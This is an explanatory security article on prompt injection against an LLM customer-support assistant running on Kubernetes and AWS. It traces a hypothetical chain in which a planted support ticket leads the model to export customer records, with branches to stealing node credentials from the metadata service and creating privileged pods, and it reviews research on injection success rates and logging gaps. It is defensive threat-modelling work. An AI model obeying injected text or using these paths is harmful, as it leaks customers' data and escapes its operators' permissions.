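# Prompt injection attacks that cross the application, container, cluster and cloud layers

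## The layers beneath an LLM endpoint

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model (LLM). The attacker supplies text, and the model follows the instructions in it instead of those of the developer or the user. If the model can only write replies, the damage mostly stays inside the conversation. But many applications also let the model search documents, query databases or send data to other services, and these applications usually run in a container on a cluster of machines in a cloud account. An injected instruction can therefore start a series of actions that passes through all these layers. Each layer has its own permissions and logs and may permit its part of the series, so staff who read only one log may find nothing wrong.

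The attack enters at the LLM endpoint, the network address where an application accepts requests for a large language model to process. From outside, it looks like any other web address. The permissions of the software underneath determine how far an attacker can get from there.

### Cloud, cluster, container and code

Engineers commonly sort that software into four layers, the "4 Cs" of cloud, cluster, container and code. *Overview of Cloud Native Security*, an older documentation page for Kubernetes, the most widely used program for managing clusters, describes this scheme. The Kubernetes project now organizes its security advice by the phases of a program's life, but the four layers are still a convenient way to show who may do what.

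It is uncertain how many LLM applications run on such a stack. In an annual survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the Kubernetes project, 66% of organisations hosting generative AI models used Kubernetes for at least part of that work, while 44% of respondents did not yet run any AI workloads on it (CNCF, 2026). The 66% figure is probably high for companies at large, because 98% of the organisations surveyed had already adopted cloud native techniques.

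A cloud account holds the machines, databases and storage that one customer rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), and keeps them separate from other accounts. Programs in the account act under roles, which are identities with lists of permissions, such as permission to read one storage area and write to another. The role a program uses to call cloud services is its execution role. The program signs each call with temporary credentials for that role, and the provider checks the signature and permissions before carrying it out.

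A cluster is a group of machines, or nodes, that Kubernetes manages as one pool. Kubernetes runs programs in pods, each of which holds one or more containers, and it divides the cluster into namespaces so that teams can keep their pods and permissions separate. Each program in a pod runs under an identity called a service account. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, if the operator doesn't name a service account for a pod, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's default account. Kubernetes also places a short-lived token for the account inside the pod, unless the operator turns this feature off. The program presents the token to the API server, the component that accepts commands to the cluster. A default account can do little more than look up which commands exist, so a service account is worth stealing only if someone has granted it more permissions.

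A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network, so that two programs on one machine do not interfere with each other. This separation is weaker than that between two machines, because containers on a node share the kernel, the core of the operating system. AWS (2025) warns its customers that "Containers are not a security boundary". Inside the container, the program runs as an operating-system user. By default that user is root, the administrator, according to *Identity and Access Management*, AWS's guide for operators of its Kubernetes service.

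The innermost layer is the application's code. It keeps customers from seeing each other's data, usually by checking a login and then limiting every query to that person's records. Access here depends on the end user's identity, which normally exists only in this layer. The cluster's service accounts and the cloud account's roles do not correspond to individual customers.

According to the older Kubernetes page, careful code cannot make up for weak outer layers. With language models, an equally important problem is that secure infrastructure does not protect the application from malicious prompts. CNCF notes that Kubernetes schedules and isolates workloads well but cannot determine whether a prompt is acceptable, whether a reply contains secrets or whether a model should have access to a given tool. A pod can be healthy by every measure the cluster takes while its model follows an attacker's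 instructions.

### How a pod obtains cloud credentials

A service account belongs to the cluster and an execution role belongs to the cloud, so a program that needs both needs a way to link them. On AWS, the operator links a role to a service account, and every pod running under that service account can then use the role. In one version of the mechanism, Kubernetes issues the pod a signed token that names its service account. The AWS identity service verifies the signature and returns temporary credentials for the role. In a newer version, an agent program on each node obtains the credentials for the pod. Neither version puts a permanent key in the container, but other code running in the pod can generally obtain the same credentials as the application.

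Operators often leave a second route open by accident. Cloud machines have a metadata service, an internal address from which a machine obtains temporary credentials for its role. AWS explains that the service spares developers from storing credentials on the machine, and that only software on the machine can reach it. That software includes pods. AWS warns that unless the operator restricts access, a pod can obtain the node's role as well as its own, and possibly the roles of other pods on the same node. The node's role often carries permissions that a chatbot doesn't need, such as attaching network interfaces. AWS recommends limiting the metadata service's replies to a single network hop, so that they reach the node but not most pods. Pods that share the node's network can still reach the service.

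### A customer-support assistant

Consider a retailer that runs a customer-support assistant on AWS. The company is invented, the arrangement ordinary. The application runs in one Kubernetes pod, under its own service account, which the operator has linked to one execution role. The model runs elsewhere, at a model provider that the application calls over the internet. Help articles, product manuals and closed support tickets sit in a vector store, a database that finds stored passages by similarity of meaning. The application offers the model three tools:

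| Tool | What it does | When people need it |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Returns passages from the vector store | Nearly every conversation |
| Order lookup | Reads an order from the order database | Most conversations |
| Record export | Writes a file of customer records to object storage | A few times a month, for support managers |

Record export is a privileged tool, meaning that it has more permissions than most requests to the application need. The developers added it for managers who use the same assistant, but left it on the list of tools that the model receives in customers' conversations.

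Network rules allow traffic to leave the retailer's network for only three destinations: the model provider, a ticketing service where the application files a summary of each conversation, and object storage, where the company keeps files. This allowed outbound traffic is called the assistant's permitted egress.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks whether an order has shipped and whether the warranty covers a cracked screen. The message arrives at the endpoint with a login session. The application checks the session and finds the customer's account number.

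The application then assembles the context, the whole text that the model will process. The context begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by tool descriptions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message. The application sends all this to the model provider with the company's key, which identifies the company but not the customer who sent the message.

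The model only returns text, in this case a tool call, which is a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. The call names the document-search tool and includes a query about screens and warranties. The application converts the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the vector store returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The application adds these passages to the context and calls the model again.

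The model's second reply calls the order lookup tool. The application signs the database request with its execution role's credentials, obtained through its service account. AWS checks that the role may read the order database. That permission covers every customer's orders, so only the application's code can check that this order belongs to this customer. The application adds the order to the context and calls the model a third time to produce the answer. It then sends the answer to the customer and files its summary with the ticketing service.

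By that third call, the context holds text from the developer, the customer, the writers of manuals and old tickets, the order database and the model itself. Unless the code adds its own rule, the model's output alone selects which tool runs. In an LLM application, the model in effect makes the authorisation decisions. CNCF contrasts this with normal Kubernetes practice, in which operators do not give full administrative rights to the programs that automate cluster work.

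### Direct and indirect prompt injection

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines prompt injection as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. The survey distinguishes it from jailbreaking, which aims to make a model violate its safety policies. An injection can have that aim too, but it can also aim to run an ordinary database query that the user never asked for.

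An injection is direct if the attacker types it and indirect if it arrives in content the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The applicant never uses the recruiter's system. In the support assistant, a closed ticket could carry a similar instruction, since customers wrote some of its text. A login at the endpoint offers no protection against this, because an innocent customer sends the request and the attacker only has to write something that the search tool will later return.

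Older kinds of injection can be prevented. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Developers prevent this by sending the intended command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the engine never interprets the contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, from which it computes a likely next token. Developers put markers in the sequence to show which parts come from the system, the user or a tool, and model makers train models to rank system text above user text and user text above tool results. But the markers are also tokens, and the ranking is learned behavior that can fail.

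Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for this habit inside the models. They wrapped identical web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, which marker surrounded the text. Then they applied the classifier to real conversations in which they had relabelled the users' messages as tool output. In four open models, the classifier still gave these messages an average probability of 76 to 88% of being user text, so the style of the writing outweighed the label. The classifier's scores also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file while it summarised a web page, they varied only the wrapping around the command. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the command scored lowest as user text, and 70% where it scored highest.

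In the same work, ordinary injections in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. The rate rose to 56–70% when Ye and colleagues added forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning. They conclude that models have memorised familiar attacks but still do not track where text comes from. That inference looks sound for the models they tested, none of which is newer than the GPT-5 generation, but the rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

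Even without an attack, models can also give instructions the wrong priority. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless but contradictory instructions, such as to write the same field name in different styles. They moved each instruction between the system message, the user's message, a tool result and a saved note without changing its wording, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. Among replies that followed one of two contradictory instructions, 72 to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, compared with 23 to 63% when they were in separate messages. In tasks that involved tools or writing files, every model in every setting followed a policy less often when it was at the start of the system message than when the same sentence was in a labelled user message. At most 3% of replies flagged the contradiction.

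Training affects which instruction a model follows. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were explicitly trained on the ranking, mostly followed the operator's instruction when they acted at all, whereas the Qwen models usually followed a later one. The results do not measure resistance to attack, since none of the instructions was malicious, but they give developers good reason not to rely on the system prompt alone to enforce a rule about tools.

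David C argues that developers may never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Detectors, training and better markers lower the chance that an attack works. David C's judgement is about how current models process text, and a different design could overturn it.

### The confused deputy

This makes the application a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its legitimate authority. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password, because the program does the damage with its own valid permissions.

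Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for before it uses its authority. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Its output comes from a context that mixes several parties' words, and nothing in a tool call reliably shows whose words produced it. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker whose text reaches the model has direct access to every tool the model can call. The author of an old ticket, for example, may in effect be able to use the support assistant's record-export tool.

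David C repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. The assistant reads customers' text in nearly every conversation, so the rule would make the export tool available in almost none of them.

Cloud roles do not enforce such a rule by themselves. AWS advises operators to give each application its own role, which keeps the assistant away from other systems' data, such as payroll. But the assistant's tools all run in one pod, and with the newer of the two AWS mechanisms an operator can link only one role to a service account. That role must include the permissions that the most powerful tool needs, and it keeps them even while the model answers a question about a cracked screen. The simplest way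 to give record export its own role is to move it into a separate pod with its own service account, where the code can require a manager's login before it writes any file.

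## The attack chain as a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can do, what the defender has to protect and which parts of a system the defender trusts. Engineers can use it to trace an attack before anyone attempts it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out a threat model for AI agents on Kubernetes. An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses a series of tool calls. The agents in the paper administer clusters, so they hold more dangerous permissions than a support assistant does, but most of the reasoning applies to both.

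In this threat model, the attacker can plant text that the agent will read, such as a line in a log or a support ticket. Podala Narasimha assumes that once the text takes effect, the attacker controls every later tool call and its arguments (the values passed to the tool). The cluster's control software, the kernel on each machine and the services that check identities and policies remain trustworthy. The assumption about tool calls is deliberately pessimistic, so that the analysis can focus on what the other layers would permit if a model obeyed an attacker, regardless of how often that happens.

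### From a closed ticket to an exported file

Suppose a customer of the invented retailer hides an instruction in a support ticket. After staff close the ticket, a nightly job copies it into the vector store. Weeks later, another customer asks about the same subject, the document-search tool returns the ticket, and the application adds it to the context. The attack has now crossed from the public side of the endpoint into the application's code. For this to happen, the retailer must store customers' text without screening it for instructions, and the ticket must resemble a customer's question closely enough for the search to find it. An attacker who types the instruction directly into the chat needs only a login.

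Next, the model returns a call to the record-export tool. The attack is still inside the code layer, but the injected text has now led to an action. The tool must be on the list the model receives in customers' conversations, as it is here, and the code must run the call without requiring a manager's login. The injection must also work on this attempt, which depends partly on chance.

The application then runs the export in its pod, under the pod's service account, and signs its requests to AWS with the linked execution role. This takes the attack from the code layer through the container and cluster into the cloud account. The export succeeds only if the role's permissions cover it. The requests carry the application's identity, so AWS cannot detect that a customer's conversation started them. Podala Narasimha proposes exchanging the user's login token for one that names both the user and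 the agent. Each tool could then allow only actions permitted to both, and a customer's request for an export would fail.

At this retailer, a customer's record includes past complaints, so the export reads the closed tickets in the vector store as well as the order database. The attack has now reached the data inside the cloud account. This step works only if the role can read the whole store and the store holds data worth stealing. Support tickets often contain such data, because people include addresses and account details when they ask for help.

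Finally, the tool writes its file to object storage, one of the three permitted destinations, and the data leaves the retailer's network. This helps the attacker only if they can read the file there. Many companies' storage areas share one provider's address. If the network rule allows that address, the export tool accepts a destination as an argument, and the role may write to storage outside the company, the instruction can name a storage area that the attacker rents. The ticketing service is another way out if the attacker can read the conversation summaries. The retailer cannot close every route. Podala Narasimha points out that the model provider has to stay on the list of allowed destinations, so any secret in the context leaves the network in normal operation.

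The attack fails if any one of these conditions is false. Podala Narasimha groups them using a rule that Simon Willison popularised and Meta later formalised. Serious harm usually requires a single session to combine text from outsiders, access to private data or powerful tools, and a way to send information out or make changes. The assistant has all three in nearly every conversation. Removing one sharply limits what a successful injection can do, even if injections remain just as likely to succeed.

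*Stop Prompt Injection at Runtime*, by the cloud security company Upwind, describes a shorter version of the chain, with four steps from a chat endpoint to a data store. It says that each step is a legitimate use of permissions already granted. Upwind sells software to detect such chains, but the retailer's example supports this claim. A scan of the retailer's settings could find all of them exactly as the engineers intended.

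### A branch into the cloud account

An attacker who wants more than one file could use the node's credentials, available from the metadata service, to get into the rest of the cloud account. None of the assistant's three tools can reach that service, so this branch of the attack needs another tool. The retailer might add one that opens couriers' web pages to check deliveries, or one that runs short programs to analyse orders. An injected instruction could point either tool at the metadata service's internal address. The list of permitted destinations would not block the request, because the list applies at the edge of the retailer's network and the request travels only from the pod to the machine beneath it.

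Whether the service answers depends on its version and settings. According to AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020), version 2 requires the caller to first open a session with a PUT request, which ordinary page fetching doesn't use. A tool that can only fetch pages therefore can't get credentials from version 2, but a tool that runs code can open the session. By default, the reply to the PUT request could travel only one network hop. This kept it from reaching most containers but also broke legitimate applications, so AWS configured new and updated Kubernetes node groups to let containers use the service.

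Requiring version 2 is therefore not enough without the single-hop limit, as the monitoring company Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* points out. As a second layer of defence, Datadog suggests blocking the address with a Kubernetes network policy. This branch is open only if both protections are missing or the pod shares the node's network.

If the request succeeds, the attack passes directly from the container into the cloud account. Kubernetes does not check permissions, because the request never goes to the API server. The attacker's access depends on the node's role. According to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata*, a node can look up information about its cluster by default, which helps an attacker explore but does not give access to the order database. The danger is greater if an operator has given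 the node more permissions for convenience. The attacker also has to use the credentials, either through the same code-running tool or by sending them out to a permitted destination.

An agent that can edit service accounts may not need the metadata service. On AWS, one way to link a role to a service account is to name the role in an annotation on the account. An agent with write access to its own namespace might try to attach a more powerful role to itself. Podala Narasimha therefore wants the platform team to control this link.

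### A branch onto the host machine

The other branch starts from a permission inside the cluster. Kubernetes lets an operator grant rights one at a time, such as reading secrets or creating workloads, which are pods and the objects that manage them. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, anyone who can create workloads in a namespace can also use the secrets, settings and storage volumes that pods there can mount. A new pod can run under any service account in the namespace, so its creator effectively gains the permissions of every service account there.

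The support assistant does not need this right, but someone might grant it if, say, the application started a separate job for each large export. The attacker would then need either a tool that lets the model choose what the job contains, or a code-running tool whose pod holds a service-account token and can reach the API server. The attacker could use the injected instruction to request a privileged pod, which runs with nearly all the powers of the machine's administrator. Kubernetes warns that users who can run such pods can gain access to the node and perhaps raise their privileges further. An attacker who gains that access has crossed from the cluster layer to the host machine and can reach the other applications on it.

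Before a new workload can run, the API server checks it through a process called admission control. An attacker can take this branch only if the cluster has no rule against privileged pods or exempts this namespace from it. Podala Narasimha recommends the standard Kubernetes rule set "restricted", which refuses privileged pods and pods that share the node's network or mount its files. Ordinary permissions can't enforce these limits because they control who may create a pod, not what it may contain. The API server enforces the admission rules itself, so they still apply if an attacker steals a token and bypasses the application.

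The two branches can join. Software on the node is one hop from the metadata service, so an attacker who has reached the host can obtain the node's cloud credentials even when the hop limit is 1. An attacker who can run code in the container but lacks permission to create workloads would probably need a flaw in the shared kernel to reach the host.

### Why a rarely used privileged tool matters

Support managers use record export a few times a month, but the tool is exposed all month because its permission stays in place. The pod automatically renews the role's temporary credentials, and each new set includes the right to export, so the exposure doesn't depend on anyone leaving a session open.

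The application also sends the tool's description to the model with every customer message, so an injected instruction can call for the tool in the middle of a question about a warranty. The attacker doesn't need inside knowledge to find it. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), a worked example from the security company Akamai, describes a fictional attack on an AI travel agent that can search for flights, take payments and send email. The attacker asks borderline questions and uses the wording of the refusals to reconstruct the list of tools and the rule that a booking requires a payment. The attacker then plans to place a forged payment result in the conversation so that the agent issues a ticket without charging anyone. Amit recommends that the booking tool look up the payment in the database itself. The example gives no success rate, but it illustrates why hiding a tool's name is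 weak protection.

Rare use also makes it harder to know what is normal. The order-lookup tool might run thousands of times a day, while three exports a month make only 36 a year, perhaps by different managers for an audit, a lawsuit and a move to new software. It is hard to say from so few cases how large an export should be or what time of day it should run, which weakens any alert based on past behavior.

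Rarity alone does not make a tool dangerous, and order lookup, which runs constantly, also needs its own checks because its role can read every customer's orders. Record export is hard to justify because it adds a large permission to every conversation and is useful in almost none. Security guides call this excessive agency. Upwind divides it into tools the job does not require, permissions broader than the task, and actions that should have needed a person's approval. Record export fits all three.

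The export tool is easier to protect because it is rarely used. A manager can easily approve three exports a month, but nobody could approve thousands of order lookups. Podala Narasimha proposes holding risky calls until a person has seen the exact arguments, and tying the approval to that one call so that an attacker cannot reuse it. The arguments matter as much as the tool's name, since exporting one customer's record and exporting all of them are calls to the same tool.

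### The promptware kill chain

Security teams often describe an intrusion as a kill chain, a series of stages, each of which gives a defender a chance to stop it. Lockheed Martin published a well-known version in 2011. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language models. It uses "promptware" for text, images or audio that make an application's model behave like malicious software, and it divides such attacks into seven stages.

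| Stage | What happens | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instruction enters the model's context | The search tool returns the closed ticket |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak makes the model do what its training or system prompt forbids | Perhaps unnecessary, since exporting records is an ordinary task |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text has the model find out what it can reach | Unnecessary if the attacker already knows the tools |
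| Persistence | The instruction survives beyond one reply | The ticket stays in the vector store |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Absent, since no tool reads from the internet |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | Possible if another model reads the conversation summary |
| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the aim | The exported file leaves the network |

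The fit is loose, partly because some terms differ from their usual meaning in cloud security. Privilege escalation usually means that an identity gains permissions it did not have, but Brodt and colleagues use it to mean overcoming the model's refusal to use abilities it already has. The retailer's main chain may need neither kind, and Brodt and colleagues accept that initial access alone can suffice if the instruction asks for something the model would do anyway. Reconnaissance also comes at a different point. Amit's attacker explores the system before writing the final instruction, while in the promptware chain the injected text directs the exploration after it arrives.

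A larger difference is that most of the seven stages take place among prompts, memories, agents and applications, and none is specific to a container, a cluster or a cloud role. The two branches belong mainly to what Brodt and colleagues call remote code execution, in which the attacker gets the application to run a program. They note that this can begin a new, conventional kill chain. In two of their cases, involving Anthropic's computer-use feature and the coding agent Devin, injected text only gave the attacker initial access, and ordinary malware carried out the rest of the attack. The promptware chain is therefore most useful for the first half of a cross-layer attack, and covers little of how the attack moves from one infrastructure layer to the next.

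Brodt and colleagues call the chain a tool for structured thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy", and say that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once. Reconnaissance is optional, as is command and control, which is possible only after persistence. In the retailer's case, one ticket provides both initial access and persistence. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which breaks injected text into components, likewise treats the chain as an operational view whose stages need not run in order.

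Brodt and colleagues tested the scheme on 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None went beyond five stages, and only two established command and control through prompts alone. They counted four or more stages in 0 of 3 attacks in 2023, 7 of 12 in 2024, and 15 of 21 from 2025 through January 2026. That makes 22 such attacks, though the paper's abstract gives at least 21 and its introduction at least 15. The choice of cases matters more than this discrepancy, because many were researchers' demonstrations, which attract attention by being elaborate. The rise may therefore reflect what people published as much as what attackers did.

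*SoK*, a survey by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), separates the stages of an attack from the types of injection. Its taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts injected text only by construction, meaning how the writer built it to influence the model, for instance by imitating a system message or disguising its wording. In comparing 44 earlier schemes with PIAtlas, the survey classes the promptware chain's reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, and lateral movement as parts of an attack's lifecycle. Direct and indirect injection, the two forms of initial access, describe delivery, and final actions such as stealing data are goals. Construction appears mainly in the techniques that Brodt and colleagues list under the first two stages.

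No particular wording makes an injection persistent. The same sentence may disappear after one reply if a customer types it into the chat, or stay dormant for months if it enters the vector store. The retailer can't judge how far an attack could go from a filter that recognises a familiar style of injection, because that depends on where the text ends up and what the model can do there.

### Low success rates and repeated tries

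Podala Narasimha's assumption that the injection succeeds may seem extreme, since most attempts fail. In the data from two public competitions that Damianakis and Psounis gathered, about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their aim. But a failed attempt usually costs the attacker only a message. If each try succeeds with probability 2%, it fails with probability 0.98, and 100 independent tries all fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

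1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

At a 2% success rate per try, an attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded by the 35th try. A defence that cut the rate tenfold, to 0.2%, would lower the chance of a success within 100 tries to about 18%, but an attacker who made 1,000 tries would still have a chance near 87%. One success can be enough. Brodt and colleagues cite Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and released about $47,000 on the 482nd attempt.

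The calculation assumes that tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of any other, and that every try has the same chance of success. Real attacks can depart from both assumptions. If the 2% average arose because one system in 50 always gave way and the other 49 never did, a hundred tries against a system picked at random would have a 2% chance of at least one success, the same as a single try. Less extreme differences between targets also reduce the figure below 87%, as does a defender who blocks an account after a few suspicious messages.

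Other departures favour the attacker, who can learn from failures and write a better instruction each time. Damianakis and Psounis report that, in preliminary tests, an automated attacker that revised its text in this way succeeded at least once on a high share of tasks, but they give no figures. The attacker also doesn't have to make each try in person. If the vector store returns the same hostile ticket in 100 conversations, the retailer's own customers supply the 100 tries. These tries are not fully independent, because the hostile text is the same each time, but the customers' questions differ and the model's replies are partly random.

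Repeated attempts help an attacker only with the parts of the chain that depend on chance. The retailer's settings do not change between attempts, so if the service account cannot create workloads, the 1,000th request for a privileged pod fails like the first. This is the best argument for Podala Narasimha's pessimism. A defender who expects many attempts should plan for the injection to work eventually and put firm limits in the layers that do not depend on how the model responds.

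### Possible paths and actual frequency

In their survey, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a threat as a harmful event that a weakness makes possible, and risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. The chain and its branches are threats in this sense. The retailer can check whether each path is open by reading its tool list, roles, network rules and admission policies, and it can close a path before anyone has used it.

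None of that shows how often attackers take the path. Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack rates and leaves the necessary experiments to future work. The 36 cases in the promptware study cannot give a frequency either, because nobody knows how many applications attackers tried or how many attempts failed unnoticed. The 87% figure is not a reliable forecast for the retailer, because both the 2% success rate and the 100 tries are assumptions. Estimating the risk would require measured success rates for the retailer's own assistant and evidence of how many people are trying to attack it.

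## What each layer's monitoring records

To count attacks on its assistant, the retailer would have to recognise them in its logs. It can collect at least six kinds. The application's own log can hold prompts, replies and tool calls, and the vector store can log its queries. A runtime sensor, usually a program on each node, records processes, file access and connections inside containers. The Kubernetes audit log lists requests to the API server. Network logs include flow logs, which list connections, and DNS logs, which list the domain names that machines look up. The cloud audit log, which AWS calls CloudTrail, lists requests to the provider's services.

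The table covers the attack in which a closed ticket leads the assistant to export customer records. Those records include past complaints, so the export reads closed tickets from the vector store as well as orders from the order database. The table applies to a retailer that has switched on every log and uses AWS services for its vector store, order database and object storage.

| Source | Search returns the ticket | Model calls the export tool | Export reads the records | File leaves the network |
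|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application and prompt logs | Customer's login, question and the ticket's text | Tool's name and arguments | Success or failure, perhaps the result | Destination, if it was an argument |
| Vector-store query log | Query and the passages returned | Nothing | A large read of closed tickets, for the complaints in customers' records | Nothing |
| Runtime sensor | Connection to the store | Connection to the model provider | More data read than usual | Connection to object storage |
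| Kubernetes audit log | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Flow and DNS logs | Addresses and volume of data | Model provider's address, perhaps its name | Addresses and volume of data | Volume of data sent to object storage |
| Cloud audit log | A query by the application's role | Nothing, since the model runs outside AWS | Reads by the role | A write by the role |

Only the application log can connect the ticket's wording to the export. The Kubernetes audit log does not record the attack because the application never sends a command to the API server. The remaining logs show a program with the right permissions reading some records and writing a file.

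*AI-Aware Threat Detection for Cloud Workloads* (Ben Naim, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a support ticket makes an agent read a table of personal data and send it to an unfamiliar domain. The runtime sensor records the new connection, the new domain and an unusual volume of reads, but not their cause. The Kubernetes log has no entries for the attack, and only the application's records contain the whole chain of events. Ben Naim describes the case but does not test it, and works for ARMO, which sells software that joins such records. The retailer's attack would be harder to notice, because its file goes to a storage service that the assistant already uses.

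The branches of the attack leave different traces. If an injected instruction sends a tool to the metadata service for the node's credentials, flow logs omit the request by design, according to AWS's *Flow log limitations*. A company can copy whole packets for inspection, but AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations* excludes metadata traffic from that too. The remaining records are the application log, the runtime sensor's output and, once the attacker uses the credentials, the cloud audit log. In the branch onto the host machine, the attacker asks the API server for a privileged pod, and the Kubernetes audit log can record that request.

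### Defaults and missing content

The retailer would have to switch on most of these logs itself. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the API server records no audit events unless the operator supplies a policy specifying what to record. On AWS's managed Kubernetes service, operators must turn on audit log delivery for each cluster, according to AWS's *Send control plane logs to CloudWatch Logs*.

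The policy also determines how much each record contains. At the Metadata level, a record includes the account, the time, the action and the type of object, but not the request body. A pod's privileges are in the body, so the record would show that the assistant's service account had created a pod, but not that the pod was privileged. Kubernetes' example policy avoids this by recording full requests for pods. The policy in AWS's *Auditing and logging* records only metadata for requests that no earlier rule covers.

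CloudTrail records management events, such as changes to a resource's settings, by default. It records data events only if the customer asks for them and pays extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. Data events include reading or writing a file in object storage, reading an item from AWS's DynamoDB database, and querying one of its vector indexes. With default settings, the retailer would have no audit record of the export's reads or of the file it wrote. Customers can limit the cost by selecting only some data events, but if the retailer selects only its own storage areas, its selection won't cover a write to an area that the attacker rents.

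CloudTrail does not record calls to the retailer's model either, because an outside company runs it. If the retailer rented a model through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, it would have a partial record. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the common types of model call are management events, which CloudTrail logs by default. The example record for such a call contains the caller's identity and address, the time and the model's name, but no prompt or reply. Calls to Bedrock's agents and searches of a Bedrock knowledge base, a managed document store, are data events, which CloudTrail does not log by default.

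Bedrock can write the prompts and replies to a separate log. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that this log is off by default. When it is on, any prompt or reply larger than 100 KB goes into a separate file in object storage, and the log entry contains only a reference to that file. Searching the log entries for a ticket's wording could therefore miss it in the longest conversations.

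A change to the application can also cause records to be lost, even if nobody changes the log settings. Bedrock has a second network address for model calls, bedrock-mantle. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classes model calls to this address as data events, and Bedrock's log of prompts and replies doesn't cover them. A developer who moved an application there could lose both the CloudTrail record and the log of prompts and replies. Alert rules that filter for the older address's events would not match the new ones. Requests through AgentCore Gateway, a service that connects agents to their tools, are also data events. AWS does not capture them by default and warns that a busy gateway can quickly generate thousands.

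AWS records flow logs only after someone sets them up, and it charges for collecting and storing them, according to its *Logging IP traffic using VPC Flow Logs*. The logs leave out queries to Amazon's own DNS server, so the retailer also needs DNS logs to see which names its machines looked up.

### Every step has permission

Even complete logs would not make the attack on the retailer obvious. Forbidden attempts stand out in an access log because they are refused, but this attack uses only permissions that the retailer has already granted. Each layer therefore authorises the action it can observe and logs it as a success.

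The export is wrong because no manager asked for it, but neither the cloud nor the cluster checks for a manager's request before allowing it. Narrower permissions would therefore help staff detect attacks as well as prevent them. If tools checked the user's permissions as well as the agent's, as Podala Narasimha proposes, the export would fail and a log would record the refusal. Such refusals should be rare enough for staff to investigate every one.

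### From a customer to a role

Each layer also identifies the caller differently. The application uses the customer's login, the model provider uses the company's key, Kubernetes uses a service account, and AWS uses an execution role. When the export reads the order database, CloudTrail attributes the read to the execution role. The record contains neither the customer's identity nor the text that caused the call.

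An investigator can recover part of the path by tracing a CloudTrail event back to Kubernetes. *EKS Role Unchaining* (2024), by Mitiga, a company that sells cloud investigation software, explains how. Each event includes the identifier of the temporary access key that signed the request, so the investigator can search for the earlier event in which AWS issued that key. With the older of AWS's two ways of giving a pod a role, this earlier event contains the namespace, the service account and details that help identify the cluster, but not the pod's name. With the newer way, it also contains the pod's name, because AWS attaches labels to the session when it issues the credentials.

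AWS turns these labels on by default. They identify the cluster, the namespace, the service account and the pod's name and unique ID, but not the end user. One pod serves many customers with the same credentials, so an investigator starting from the cloud logs can trace an action to the pod but not to one of the several conversations it was handling at the time. Mitiga also considers the search too slow to do by hand for every event, and automates it.

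If the retailer traces the attack from the pod to the conversation, it will find the name of a customer who asked an innocent question rather than the attacker, who wrote a ticket weeks earlier. To find the attacker, staff need to know which passages the vector store returned and who filed the ticket that contained them. A direct injection is easier to trace because the conversation is under the attacker's own login.

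### Matching records without a shared identifier

Engineers can link records across these logs with a shared identifier, a value that appears in several of them. The application could assign each customer request a number and log it with every prompt, search and tool call. The export tool could put the same number in the name of the file it creates, so the number also appears in the storage record.

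The infrastructure doesn't number conversations itself, so recording a conversation's number takes deliberate work. Bedrock fills in every field of its prompt log automatically except an optional set of labels that the caller supplies, where a developer could put the number. Without it, the record has the role's name and an identifier for that single model call, and one customer question may need three calls. When a model streams its reply, CloudTrail adds a second event at the end with the original call's identifier. This links the two events to each other, but not to the customer's session.

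Network records are harder to match because their fields describe connections rather than requests. AWS's *Flow log records* lists addresses, ports, times, and counts of packets and bytes. By default, one record can combine up to ten minutes of traffic, although the limit is one minute on machines with AWS's Nitro hardware. If the assistant started one conversation a second, a ten-minute record could belong to any of 600 conversations. Times are approximate, since a flow's recorded start can be up to 60 seconds after its first packet passed. CloudTrail's files list events in no particular order.

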